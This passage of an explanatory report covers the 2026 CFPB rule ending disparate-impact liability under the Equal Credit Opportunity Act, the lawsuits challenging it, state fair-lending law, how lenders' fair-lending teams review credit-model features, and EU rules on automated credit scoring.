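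- **Earlier rulings.** By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims and two have assumed it without deciding. The CFPB considers these rulings thinly reasoned. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

The CFPB also argues that disparate-impact liability burdens developers of AI models and pushes lenders to consider race so that their results look balanced, which may be unconstitutional. Opponents replied that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this.

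The answer depends on how much weight a court gives to the missing phrase. The CFPB's reading is plausible, but section 805(a) shows that the phrase is not always necessary. The rule cannot settle the question, because courts have not had to defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes since *Loper Bright* (2024). A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, though NCLC notes that the court would have to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

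### Lawsuits against the rule

Two nonprofit groups and two private consultancies filed the first challenge to the rule in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the rule is arbitrary, conflicts with the statute and exceeds the CFPB's authority, that the agency skipped required procedures, and that the rule is invalid because of how the acting director was appointed. The lead plaintiff, the National Fair Housing Alliance, warns that the change makes harmful lending algorithms more likely. Rice and Swesnik worked there when they wrote their critique of credit scores.

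The plaintiffs must first show that the rule harms them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees this as a possible obstacle, because an organisation must prove that the rule directly interfered with its core activities. The Alliance says lenders will lose interest in reducing disparate impact and stop working with it on the subject.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on July 21. Both sides want the judge to decide the case without a trial. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they will not finish their written arguments until January 12, 2027, and as of September 2026 the court had not scheduled a hearing.

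A second group sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced for NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil-rights organisation, and an association of Massachusetts community development groups. They challenge all three main parts of the rule, which end the effects test, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two district courts are considering the same rule and could reach different conclusions.

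### Mortgages and state law

Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. NCLC says the Act also covers other loans secured by a home and loans to improve one, so an unsecured loan for a new kitchen could fall under it, but the same loan for a car would not. The Act does not list age as a protected characteristic, so older applicants could not use it to challenge a penalty on home ownership as age discrimination.

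For other loans, state law matters most. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws, and says that state courts need not give much weight to the CFPB's reading of the federal Act. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the result a "compliance minefield" for banks. A national lender has to either use one model that satisfies the strictest state or maintain several versions.

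State rules face challenges too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association asked a federal court in September to strike down the rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The CFPB raised much the same objection to its own former standard.

A state can challenge a lender over a single feature in its model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's model had used the default rate of former students at an applicant's college, which the attorney general alleged put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. No court ruled on the allegations. A review that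 looked only for counter-intuitive feature directions would probably have passed this feature, because few people would find it odd for a model to treat a high default rate at a college as a sign of risk.

### How fair-lending teams review features

Neither the old federal standard nor the new one specifies how a lender should test a model. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about what they do in practice. The interviews took place before the CFPB completed its rule. They approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, so the sample is not representative.

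Every lender in the study that fell under fair-lending law had a dedicated fair-lending team. Reviews typically begin with the list of features, from which staff remove protected characteristics. They ask whether each remaining feature is "intuitively related" to creditworthiness, then look for features that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. As described, this review covers which features enter a model, not whether each one raises or lowers predicted default risk, so home ownership could pass in either case.

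Lenders usually also compare outcomes between groups when they test models used to decide who gets credit, or at what price. They differ in which measures they use and how large a gap prompts them to investigate. One participant's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. It considers a model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the historical one.

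That check can miss a proxy. In the earlier example where ownership has no effect of its own, group members default at 20 percent and non-members at 10 percent. The model without group membership predicts averages of about 14 percent for members and 13 percent for non-members. The predicted gap is much smaller than the real one, so the model would pass.

Most lenders in the study respond to a disparity by removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. Several participants said this no longer works for complex models, which is consistent with how retrained models tend to put more weight on features correlated with the one removed. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

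There is no agreed limit on how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. Some lenders accept no loss. One participant described modellers who rejected an alternative model that scored 0.49 on a measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50. The same participant asked why lenders that let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it would not accept such a loss to reduce a disparity. Business executives usually make the final decision and can overrule the fair-lending team.

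Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build the models, for fear of disparate treatment. At one institution, when a model failed the test, its developers learned that they had to change it but not what was wrong with it. Another gives developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, so they cannot work out applicants' race from repeated results. These practices are some evidence against the CFPB's concern that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to balance results by race. In this sample, fear of using race often stopped lenders from adopting methods that could have reduced disparities.

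Participants said regulators' examinations motivated their work more than the risk of private lawsuits did. One said their institution would not review its models this way if fair-lending law posed no legal risk. This suggests that some lenders will test less now that the CFPB has stopped looking for disparate impact, though state law and the Fair Housing Act still give them reasons to continue.

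### European rules on scores and explanations

EU law gives applicants a better chance of learning a feature's direction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after a German credit bureau gave the lender her score. The bureau argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so these rules can apply to a credit bureau even when the lender takes the final step.

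*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what applicants may find out about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of one. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

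An explanation of that kind reveals the sign of a feature's effect. A rejected homeowner would learn that the model would have approved the same application from a renter, whereas a US notice could just give "housing status" as the reason. But the explanation would not show whether the weight on housing came from a link to ethnicity or age. If an explanation would expose trade secrets, the company has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the applicant's rights against the company's.

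The EU's AI Act classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, check the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Lenders must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use the system. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

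The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. They could then measure how much of a feature's weight comes from its link to an ethnic group without having to estimate ethnicity from names and addresses.
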